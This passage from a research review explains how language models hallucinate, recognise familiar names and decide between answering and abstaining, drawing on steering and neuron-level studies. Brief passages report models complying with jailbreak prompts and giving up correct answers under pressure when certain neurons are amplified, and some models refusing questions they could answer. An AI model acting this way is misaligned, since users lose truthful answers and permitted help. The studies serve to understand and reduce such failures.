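The objection is much weaker for patterns that hold in most cases but not all. Mehri and Schütze give the example of Mary, who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French. A model should infer that her native language is French, although the inference could be wrong. They argue that such inferences are part of what makes language models useful, and that it may be a mistake to expect models to say only what their training data state or logically imply. The surname links in Wang, Dong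 and colleagues' experiment also held in most cases but not all. Every training profile was accurate, yet a model that guessed from surnames would sometimes be wrong about new people. Not guessing would avoid those errors but also lose the correct guesses, and any learner faces some version of this trade-off.

Even where the objection is right, it supports the idea that true and false inferences come from the same learning process. If inferring Assembly from Brazil is correct generalization, the form of the data doesn't distinguish it from inferring French from Paris. To treat them differently, a model would need other knowledge, such as that people usually speak the language of the place where they live but can learn any programming language. The five models probably already had some of that knowledge. It may have helped them learn the true link, but in most cases it didn't stop them from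 learning the arbitrary ones.

### How new facts damage old ones

Huang and colleagues present their work as an explanation of why fine-tuning on new facts causes hallucinations, but their experiment covers only unsupported answers about the new people. Gekhman and colleagues studied wrong answers to questions about other subjects, many of which the model could answer before fine-tuning.

The researchers first checked which facts Google's PaLM 2-S had stored by asking about each one with ten different prompts and sampling several answers each time. If the model never gave the right answer, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If they stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts,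 and they had done little harm.

Longer training was harmful. With only unknown facts in the training data, accuracy on facts that the model had known well fell from 96% at the early stopping point to 56% after 50 passes through the data. With only well-known facts, it stayed above 98%. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fitted the results closely:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

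Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested three possible causes of these hallucinations. The model might learn a general habit of answering without any basis, it might lack the capacity to store more facts, or new facts might interfere with old ones about similar things. To distinguish these causes, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names such as "Bergadena", a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

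The model learned the new facts perfectly whether they used realistic names or codes. After a million new facts, its accuracy on old facts had fallen by 39 percentage points with realistic names but by no more than 4 with codes. The drops should have been similar if the cause were a general habit of baseless answering or a lack of capacity. Partly scrambled names caused an intermediate drop. Accuracy fell more for the types of name whose hidden states had more closely resembled those for real cities before fine-tuning.

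Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links each subject's hidden state to an answer. When training links Bergadena to Greece, it also changes the logit of "Greece" for Milan:

change for Milan ≈ learning rate × push toward "Greece" × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

The overlap is large for two city-like names and small for a code. With enough such changes, "Greece" can overtake "Italy" as the answer for Milan. The formula greatly simplifies a real network, and Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict which facts will be damaged most, not exactly how much. If a new fact did apply to similar places, as the label for Paris applied to Munich, the same kind of spread would make the model's answers about those places more accurate.

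Besides interference, another cause may be that training on new facts reduces the model's attention to the name in a question. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found this reduction using invented people with birth years, death years, majors and universities. The damage was worst when every training example of one type, such as every major, was new. Accuracy on known facts of that type then fell by more than half. Limiting changes to attention during training reduced the damage, which suggests that the loss of attention was partly responsible.

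This agrees with an earlier theoretical result in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) that training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name and give a generic, plausible answer, even if it has stored the correct answer. Such errors would resemble unassociated hallucinations, since they depend little on the subject. The wrong answer about Milan is different because it comes from Milan's resemblance to another name.

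Some of the damage is avoidable. Dang and colleagues used training data made up mostly of new facts and put the known ones at the end. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes a model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. In their main experiment, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on old facts by about 15 percentage points from its peak, while self-distillation reduced it by about 2. With self-distillation, the model still learned nearly as many of the new facts.

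So a model can learn new facts without losing many old ones, but it is less clear whether it would still draw useful inferences from the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues deliberately used isolated facts that imply little else, so they could not test whether self-distillation would also weaken inferences, such as that someone who lives in Tokyo speaks Japanese.

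## How a model recognises names it knows

Unless a model can detect that a name is unfamiliar, it will give a birthplace for Brenda Johnston, about whom it has stored nothing, as readily as for Barack Obama. Researchers have found a signal for name familiarity in several families of models. The signal reflects how well a model knows a name, not whether it can answer a particular question about that name, and it has little effect on how some models respond.

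### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used Wikidata to collect basketball players, films, cities and songs. They had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete statements of fact about each one, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They labeled a subject known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. The researchers acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, since a model can guess a fact correctly, or get the few tested facts wrong despite having learned others about the subject.

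They then used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden state at the last token of each name into features. For each feature, they calculated

separation score = share of known subjects that activate it − share of unknown subjects that activate it

The researchers scored each feature on each type of subject by subtracting the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. They reversed the subtraction to find features that respond to unknown names. In an invented example, a feature that is active for 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75 for players. If it scores 0.70 for films, 0.65 for songs and 0.40 for cities, its lowest score is 0.40. The researchers chose the features whose lowest scores were highest, which ruled out any that recognized only one type of subject. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random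 tokens.

The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then leveled off. The chosen known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

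The finding also holds in a much larger, newer model. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown subjects with an AUROC of 0.81, again in the middle layers. An ordinary probe reached 0.89 on the same measure.

The signal also comes in degrees. Galeone and colleagues found an attention head in Gemma 2 2B that separated common real names from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.99. Part of the signal may come from the words themselves, because the length of a name's vector before the first layer was enough to distinguish real names from invented ones 83% of the time.

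### From recognition to refusal

Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base models, before instruction tuning, and then tested them in the chat versions. They put 100 questions about unknown subjects to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they steered it with the unknown-name feature, it refused almost every time. Steering with the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but editing the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction reduced them greatly.

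Individual answers changed in the same way. The model normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but invented details about him when the researchers added the known-name feature. It refused to answer about a famous player when they added the unknown-name feature. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from the base models, so instruction tuning probably used an existing signal instead of creating a new one.

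The signal seems to affect retrieval as well as refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that extract a subject's attributes gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced that weight even for a known name, and adding the known-name feature increased it.

If the model ordinarily works this way, an unfamiliar name makes it retrieve less and makes it more likely to refuse. Strengthening the unknown-name signal to prevent false answers would then also weaken true recall. A familiar name would make the heads read more from the subject's hidden state, whether or not the requested fact is there.

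### Natural values and very strong steering

The vectors that Ferrando and colleagues added were about twice as long as the hidden states they modified. Adding vectors that large could change the model's behavior through pathways that the feature doesn't normally affect.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and confirmed that both features separate known from unknown names, with AUROCs of 0.87 for the known-name feature and 0.75 for the unknown-name feature. Strong steering with the unknown-name feature raised the abstention rate on 400 questions about unknown subjects from 33% to 79%.

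They then set this feature to a value near the top of its natural range, but only at the last token of the name. Abstentions rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When they set it to the far higher value that steering produces, abstentions rose by 12 points.

Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown subjects and swapped a feature's values between them. If the feature determined whether the model abstained, giving a known name the value from an unknown name should make the model abstain about as often as it does for unknown names. Swapping the unknown-name feature reproduced only 12% of the difference in abstentions between known and unknown names, and swapping the known-name feature reproduced 5%. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

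Familiarity seems to matter more when researchers change more than one feature. Che and Li repeated the exchange along the direction between the average hidden states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known names the value of unknown ones raised abstentions by about 40 points, nearly the whole natural difference between the two groups. Giving unknown names the value of known ones lowered abstentions by only about 3 points. In Gemma 2 2B, the first change raised abstentions by about 7 points and the second lowered them by about 17. The small fall in Llama may mean that copies of the information remained elsewhere, since the change affected only one token in one layer.

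Che and Li also tested retrieval. Gemma's accuracy was 11 points higher when questions used a subject's common name, such as the video game title *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when they used a rare alias, such as BFP4F. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of this difference, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none. The hidden state at the name clearly affects retrieval, but this feature, at natural values, doesn't seem to be the part responsible. Che and Li did not check whether the change in attention also requires very strong steering.

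Attempts to use single features as controls have also failed. Galeone and colleagues amplified a different unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B by up to 50 times without changing how often the model refused. Che and Li report that Vicentino steered one feature in Qwen3.6-27B without making the model's confidence match its knowledge any better, and that removing several features increased hallucination.

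### Refusal as the default in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. They began with Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't know. Without chat formatting, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

In the attribution graph for the apology, features related to sports promoted the name of a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly. Features that are active on any chat prompt activated the "can't answer" group, so refusal appears to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the group further, and these also seem to switch on by default whenever a name appears.

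For Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. Features specific to Jordan activated others that represent known subjects and known answers, and those suppressed the "can't answer" features. The model then answered "basketball". Claude therefore seems to refuse by default and to answer only when features that represent knowledge suppress the refusal.

To test this, the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

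Contrary to one prediction, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by much more than their natural activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that the features they found are only part of the mechanism. Che and Li found the same weakness in the Gemma experiments.

The default can fail, as it did when Claude was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one.

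For Batson, none of the known-answer features were active. For Karpathy, several known-subject and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the features that lead to refusal. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-subject and known-answer features, Claude eventually refused.

Recognising the name had apparently switched off the default, even though the model had no correct paper to give. Once it started to answer, the model named a paper that fitted the information it had about Karpathy, who works on deep learning. The result resembles an associated hallucination, although Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how much the answer depended on the name.

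### Familiar names without reliable facts

Work on Polish models shows how much better a model can be at recognising names than at knowing facts about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied four models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters. The models answered questions about who or what each of 504 subjects was. The subjects were athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with equal numbers of famous, obscure and invented names.

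A probe that read the hidden state just before the answer separated famous from invented names almost perfectly in every model. So did a simpler measure of how concentrated a layer's activity is. Each neuron's share is its squared activity divided by the sum of the squares for the whole layer, and

concentration = sum of the squared shares

The concentration would be 1 if one neuron carried all the activity, and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons were equally active. This measure or a closely related one, whichever worked better, scored AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00.

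These scores come from the best layer, but shuffling the labels and choosing the best layer again rarely gave more than about 0.7. The same measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00, so the scores do not depend on invented names looking strange. The measures also separated obscure real athletes from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, so spelling or plausibility probably contributes something.

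Brzezinka then sampled five answers about each athlete and had another language model grade the answers about the 42 famous athletes. The table gives the number of famous athletes for whom all five answers were correct.

| Bielik model | Probe AUROC, famous against invented | Correct by a strict standard | Correct by a lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
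| 7B | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model recognized famous athletes as well as the largest did, but its answers were far less reliable. In a typical error, it identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly but then credited him with a world championship he never won. Some answers also failed the strict standard because a length limit had cut them off, so the lenient counts are probably fairer.

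The familiarity signals were much worse at separating the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. A probe scored 0.93 in the largest model under one grading threshold, but 0.58 in the smallest model under the threshold that divided the athletes most evenly. The sample of 42 athletes is too small to establish whether the hidden states contain a weak signal of correctness.

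### Models that recognize a name and answer anyway

The Bielik models almost never used their familiarity signal to refuse a question or hedge an answer. Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged answer among the four models' 2,520 answers, two-thirds of which were about obscure or invented athletes. Both refusals came from the 11-billion-parameter model.

The instruction to answer in one sentence may have made refusals less likely, but it didn't prevent them in another model. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones.

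*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) extended the work to 12 models and 1,200 real Polish subjects, chosen to cover the full range of Wikipedia page views. In Bielik and PLLuM, two families with extra training on Polish text, the familiarity score rose with a subject's popularity. The average correlations were 0.28 to 0.57, compared with no more than 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. The two larger PLLuM models had stronger correlations than the models they were built from, so the Polish training was probably responsible.

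The signal was less finely graded in the models that used it. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never refused in 1,600 answers each. Gemma-4-12B often refused, but its refusals depended on the type of subject as well as on familiarity. It refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, and only 3% of the time for real cities.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures whether models recognize particular names, found that one group of models often refused, while another always produced a confident biography.

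In Gemma-4-12B, familiarity can almost completely control whether the model refuses. Brzezinka steered the model along the difference between its average hidden states for famous athletes and for the rest. Pushing toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing toward "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Steering equally hard in random directions never produced a refusal and often made the output nonsense.

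These pushes were much smaller than those in the original Gemma 2 experiments. The study's formula implies that the added vector was about 13% as long as the hidden state when refusals disappeared, and about 39% when they reached 100%. But Brzezinka applied it at every token, including while the model wrote its answer, so the result doesn't show that the model's refusals normally depend on this direction. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also found directions that change how a model handles unknown subjects, with little disruption to its other behavior.

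Galeone and colleagues had found that the same kind of direction made fabrication more common in Gemma 2 2B. The two studies used different questions, but the link between familiarity and refusal probably also varies between models. A model could therefore have an excellent familiarity signal and still need further training to abstain.

### New questions about familiar subjects

A model can be familiar with a subject and still be unable to answer a particular question about it. Ferrando and colleagues count a film as known if the model can name its director and release year, even if the model can't name anyone in the cast.

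A model can work out whether Obama was born further west than Elvis Presley, but it probably can't work out the name of one of his childhood neighbors, if both questions are new to it. Obama's name is equally familiar in both, so a model that relied only on familiarity to decide whether to answer would answer both. The familiarity signal would allow the sound extrapolation about his birthplace, but it wouldn't prevent a false answer about the neighbor.

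Cheang and colleagues' results suggest how much such a signal could help. If Llama-3-8B had refused every question about the least popular people, it would have avoided many false answers and lost few correct ones. But almost half of its answers about the most popular people would still have been false.

Unfamiliarity with a name can also be misleading, because the model may still be able to answer correctly. If a prompt says that Michael Batkin has just won a squash tournament and then asks which sport he plays, the model can take the answer from the prompt. A surname can also suggest a nationality, as with Astrid Lindgren. A model that refused because the name was unfamiliar would miss these correct answers. The experiments on Claude and the Polish models don't show how often this happens, because their prompts supplied no such information.

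Some signals may be more specific to the question. Among questions the model didn't refuse, Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that differed between correct and wrong answers at a token just before the answer began. The best one, in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. But the questions covered both known and unknown subjects, so some of that score may come from detecting whether the subject was familiar.

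Brzezinka partly addressed this problem by controlling for the subject's type and its popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The familiarity probe still helped predict which subjects Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B would get wrong. But page views are only a rough measure of what a model has learned. Every question also asked only who or what the subject was, so the result doesn't show that the probe could distinguish an answerable question about Obama from an unanswerable one.

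Activity was weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so requiring a stronger signal before answering might have prevented the false attribution. It would also block some correct answers about moderately well-known people. Gemma-4-12B may already be refusing questions it could answer correctly. The seven famous athletes it consistently refused to describe were mostly those with the lowest familiarity scores, although Brzezinka did not test whether the model could have described them correctly.

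## The components that decide between answering and abstaining

A model needs more than name recognition to decide whether to answer a question. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for the attention heads and MLP layers that control this decision. Others have searched for single neurons linked to false answers. If these components were separate from those that recall and combine facts, engineers could change when a model answers without changing its knowledge.

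### Measuring the choice before the first word

Nguyen and colleagues measured the choice at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They drew up a list of 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and counted every other token as the beginning of an answer. Then

margin = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

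A positive margin means the model prefers to answer. The researchers tested ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. Half of the questions were answerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ concern things nobody knows, such as future events and unsolved problems. In SQuAD 2.0, they come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. In MuSiQue, they require several documents, one of which is missing. The sign of the margin matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

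The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had a good deal of information about which were which. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. A false commitment is answering when the model should have abstained, and a false abstention is abstaining when it could have answered.

### One decision as a sum

Like the logits, the margin is a sum of contributions from all the heads and MLP layers, plus a constant. Positive contributions favor answering and negative ones favor abstaining.

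In one of the study's examples, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. KUQ labels this question unanswerable because it is an open research problem, but the model answered yes. The table breaks down the model's margin, showing the 20 largest contributions from the components that Nguyen and colleagues identified as important.

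| Source | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| MLP layer 19 | +8.27 |
| Nine other components that favored answering | +4.35 |
| Ten components that favored abstaining | −8.09 |
| Everything else in the model | +3.41 |
| Margin | +7.94 |

A margin of 7.94 makes the best answering token about 2,800 times as probable as the best abstaining one. Without layer 19's contribution, the others would add up to −0.33, slightly in favor of abstaining. Actually removing that layer would also change what later layers do. The two strongest contributions toward abstaining came from MLP layers 21 and 27.

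The second example shows a weakness of the measure, which is that some of the false commitments it counts are not false answers. A passage about a Scottish election reported that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to parliament, and the question asked whose key figures had returned. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's did not return. The 20 largest contributions from the important components added up to −5.22, but the rest of the model contributed about +6.6, so the margin was positive. The study counts this as a false commitment, although the reply is close to what the passage reports and corrects the question's false premise.

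### Finding the components

To find the important components, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They trained only the gates. In the first phase, they trained them to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

The researchers then continued from that result in two separate runs, one with added pressure to open every gate and the other with added pressure to close every gate. They labeled a component abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open, and commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close. They dropped components whose gates followed the pressure in both runs. They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept only the components that received the same label at least eight times.

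The components that remained, which the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit, made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's heads and MLP layers, with a median of 5.2%. The circuit is less localized than these percentages suggest, because an entire MLP layer, with its thousands of neurons, counts as one component. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit has 53 components, or 7.6% of the total, but these include about half of the model's MLP layers.

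The labels are also easy to misread. Whether training opens or closes a gate depends on

difference = average contribution on answerable questions − average contribution on unanswerable questions

A component with a positive difference tends to be labeled commitment-promoting, and one with a negative difference tends to be labeled abstention-promoting. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It favors answering both times, but its label is abstention-promoting. Conversely, a good "I don't know" signal would contribute nothing on answerable questions and, say, −3 on unanswerable ones, but its label under the same rule would be commitment-promoting.

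### Early pressure to answer, late pressure to abstain

The researchers tracked the running total of contributions through the layers. For unanswerable questions, the total rose in favor of answering over the first 80% of the layers, whether the models went on to answer or decline. It then fell sharply for the questions they declined. For the ones they answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through, and the drop that followed was too late or too small to make them decline.

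The positions of the components fit this pattern. Sixty percent of the way through the layers, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones in all ten models, and in two models no abstention-promoting component had appeared yet. By the final layers, there were about as many of one kind as the other. The running totals are the better evidence because of the problem with the labels.

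Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models build up a tendency to answer and then often correct it too weakly. But the totals include only direct contributions to the margin. Early layers may also detect that a question is unanswerable and pass this information to later layers, and the totals would not count this as an early contribution toward abstaining.

### Removing and amplifying the components

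Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models worse at telling answerable from unanswerable questions. The margin's AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with about 0.07 after removing the same number of random components from outside the circuit. In Qwen 3.5 4B, it fell from 0.73 to 0.40, which is worse than chance.

The removal also made models answer more often. On average, 31.7% of all decisions changed from abstaining to answering and 3.4% changed the other way, so switching off the supposedly commitment-promoting components is not a way to prevent false answers. Nguyen and colleagues call the increase counterintuitive, but the way they assign the labels may explain it. If some of these components mainly push against answering unanswerable questions, removing them takes away part of the model's ability to abstain. The method also selects components because their contributions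 differ between the two kinds of question, so some loss of AUROC was to be expected.

Removing the abstention-promoting components lowered the AUROC by only 0.03. It moved 17.1% of decisions toward answering and 7.8% toward abstaining, mostly on questions where the margin had been fairly small.

The researchers also amplified components by multiplying their outputs by up to 3. The table compares the results with those of a classifier that reads the circuit's components without changing them. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model made the right choice between answering and abstaining. Because half of the questions were answerable, it equals 100% minus the average of the two error rates. The study doesn't report the classifier's false commitment rate, but the classifier's accuracy and false abstention rate imply that it is about 24.5%.

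| Method | False commitment | False abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 29.6% | 32.0% | 69.2% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% | 69.4% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| Classifier that reads the components | 24.5% | 12.7% | 81.4% |

Amplifying the components that promote abstention prevented 99 false commitments and caused 95 false abstentions for every 1,000 questions of each kind. The models abstained more often on both kinds of question but became no better at telling them apart.

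Much stronger amplification had different effects in the two groups. Multiplying the commitment-promoting outputs by 10 cut false abstentions to about 6%, but multiplying the abstention-promoting ones by 1,000 left false commitments at about 26%. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the abstaining signal is intrinsically weaker. But changes this large overwhelm the rest of the model's activity, and any first token outside the list of 17 counts as an answer, even if it begins nonsense. A model that has stopped working properly would therefore usually be counted as answering.

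### Reading the components without changing them

The classifier is a small neural network that takes each circuit component's contribution to the margin and estimates whether the question is answerable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system abstains. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points, and false abstentions fell to well under half their original rate.

The classifier can do better than the margin because adding up the contributions discards information. In the multiple sclerosis example, one very large contribution outweighed many smaller ones that favored abstaining. A different question could produce the same total through moderate contributions that nearly all favor answering. The classifier can learn to treat these patterns differently, whereas amplification makes the same change for every question. The classifier correctly abstained in both examples above.

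The choice of components mattered. A classifier that read an equal number of random components from outside the circuit was right only 69.4% of the time, about the same as the unchanged models. A simpler linear classifier kept most of the improvement (10.6 points). But HaMI, an existing detector that reads whole hidden states, reached 79.2%, so reading just the circuit has only a small advantage.

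The benefit also varied by question set. On KUQ, accuracy rose from 71% to 92%, perhaps partly because questions about unsolved problems and the future tend to be worded differently from ordinary ones. On MuSiQue, accuracy rose from 70% to 77%, but the classifier's reported precision and recall imply that false commitments increased from about 12% to 26%, while false abstentions fell from 47% to 19%, so the classifier mainly corrected models that had been too cautious. The classifier also improved accuracy on two question sets it had not seen in training, by an average of 6.9 points across 12 models, including one with 27 billion parameters and one with 35 billion.

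The study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. If a model wrongly says that Obama was born in Chicago, the study counts this as a correct decision to answer, so the 12.2-point gain does not mean that more of the answers are true. The unanswerable questions also differ from a question about Brenda Johnston's birthplace, which may well have an answer that the model never stored. The classifier shows that a system can reduce both needless refusals and false answers to questions with no available answer. It does not prevent associated hallucinations, in which the model recalls the wrong thing about a familiar subject.

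### Neurons linked to false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for much smaller parts, and they did study wrong answers to answerable questions. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions from TriviaQA. They kept 1,000 questions that a model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times without refusing. For each MLP neuron at each token, they calculated

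contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds ÷ length of the vector the whole layer adds

They averaged this over the tokens of the answer itself, such as a name, and separately over the rest of the response. Then they trained a linear classifier to pick out the answer tokens of false responses. The training penalized nonzero weights, so the classifier used very few neurons. They use the name H-Neurons for those with positive weights, which are more active during false answers.

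In six models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, H-Neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, that is about 35 out of 348,160. The classifiers identified false answers to new TriviaQA questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, which were not in their training data, they reached 66% to 76%. On questions about invented things, accuracy ranged from 72% to 97% in five models but was 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, lower than with random neurons.

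Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher activity generally made models accept more false premises in questions, such as that cats have feathers, and follow more false information in prompts. It also generally made them abandon more correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" and comply with more harmful requests in prompts designed to get around safety training. The increases were not steady in every model, and they tended to be smaller in larger models.

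Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a general tendency to give users what they seem to want even at the expense of truth. On this view, inventing an answer is one form of compliance. The evidence that the neurons cause false answers to ordinary factual questions is indirect, because none of the four tests measured how often the models gave such answers. A model that relies on the prompt over its own memory will repeat false information in the prompt, but the same tendency lets it answer correctly when the prompt contains news from after its training.

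Gao and colleagues also argue that H-Neurons arise in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict the next token. Their classifiers still separated true from false answers better than chance in the base versions of all six models, which had not yet been instruction-tuned. In most models, instruction tuning also changed the H-Neurons less than it changed other neurons. The classifier result shows that the neurons were linked with false answers before instruction tuning, but it doesn't show that they were already linked with compliance. Base models also have features for known and unknown names.

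The researchers say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination, and that the hard part is reducing it while keeping the model useful.

### Many neurons carry the same signal

Even if a classifier uses only a few neurons, many more may matter. When two neurons are nearly always active together, a penalty on nonzero weights tends to leave one with a nonzero weight and set the other's to zero. Which one is kept depends on small chance variations in the data.

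Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested whether this had happened by repeating the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, using three sets of questions. The classifiers again detected false answers, with AUROCs in Gemma of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches.

The particular neurons were much less reliable. Of the 22 that the method selected in Gemma across the three sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it had not selected. When the researchers drew new random samples from the same training data and repeated the search, the overlap between two selections was

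overlap = neurons in both selections ÷ neurons in either selection

and averaged 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the question set. A different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons instead of choosing among them, gave a top group that included no more than a quarter of the original selection.

No neuron was selected for all three question sets. Four of the ten neurons selected for TriviaQA were also among the eight selected for the biomedical questions, far more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons. TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one neuron in common, and the biomedical questions and NQ-Open had none. Yet every classifier scored above chance on the other two sets, even where the search had selected entirely different neurons. This is probably because many neurons carry a partly shared signal and each search picks out a few of them.

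Cavus and colleagues also switched the neurons off. Accuracy in Gemma fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, although it might have been expected to rise if the neurons caused false answers. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of this small drop may not be specific to the neurons they identified. The researchers interpret the result as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. That effect is in the wrong direction for preventing false answers, and it suggests that the neurons also contribute to correct ones. Both models were versions of Gemma 3 4B, so the result may not hold for other families.

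In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found similar redundancy in three medical models and a general one. Their best probes detected false answers to medical questions with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86, before the model had written anything. Carefully chosen neurons did better than random ones only when the probe used fewer than about 50. Probes that used 500 random neurons from a single layer did almost as well as the best probes, and better than probes that used the whole layer. Changing the most predictive neurons did not reliably control hallucination, and worked little better than changing random ones.

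### Signals that differ between subjects

The signal also seems to vary with the kind of question. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained H-Neuron classifiers on six kinds of task in five models. The average AUROC was 0.78 on new examples of the training task but only 0.56 on other tasks. Transfer between legal and science questions was better, at about 0.7. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgments, so its predictions were usually the reverse of the truth.

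Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no single neural signature, but several of their tasks were hardly about hallucination. For example, models had to classify the mood of financial news or decide whether a piece of code was vulnerable, and any wrong choice counted as a hallucination. Suppose a model says "yes" too often in one task and "no" too often in another. A classifier that partly detects which answer the model is giving would then do well on the first task and worse than chance on the second. Classifiers transferred better between Cavus and colleagues' three sets, which all contain open-ended factual questions. This suggests that the mix of tasks explains some of the failure to transfer in Vaddi and Vaddi's results.

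Vaddi and Vaddi also switched off the neurons in three of the models. The rate of wrong answers changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

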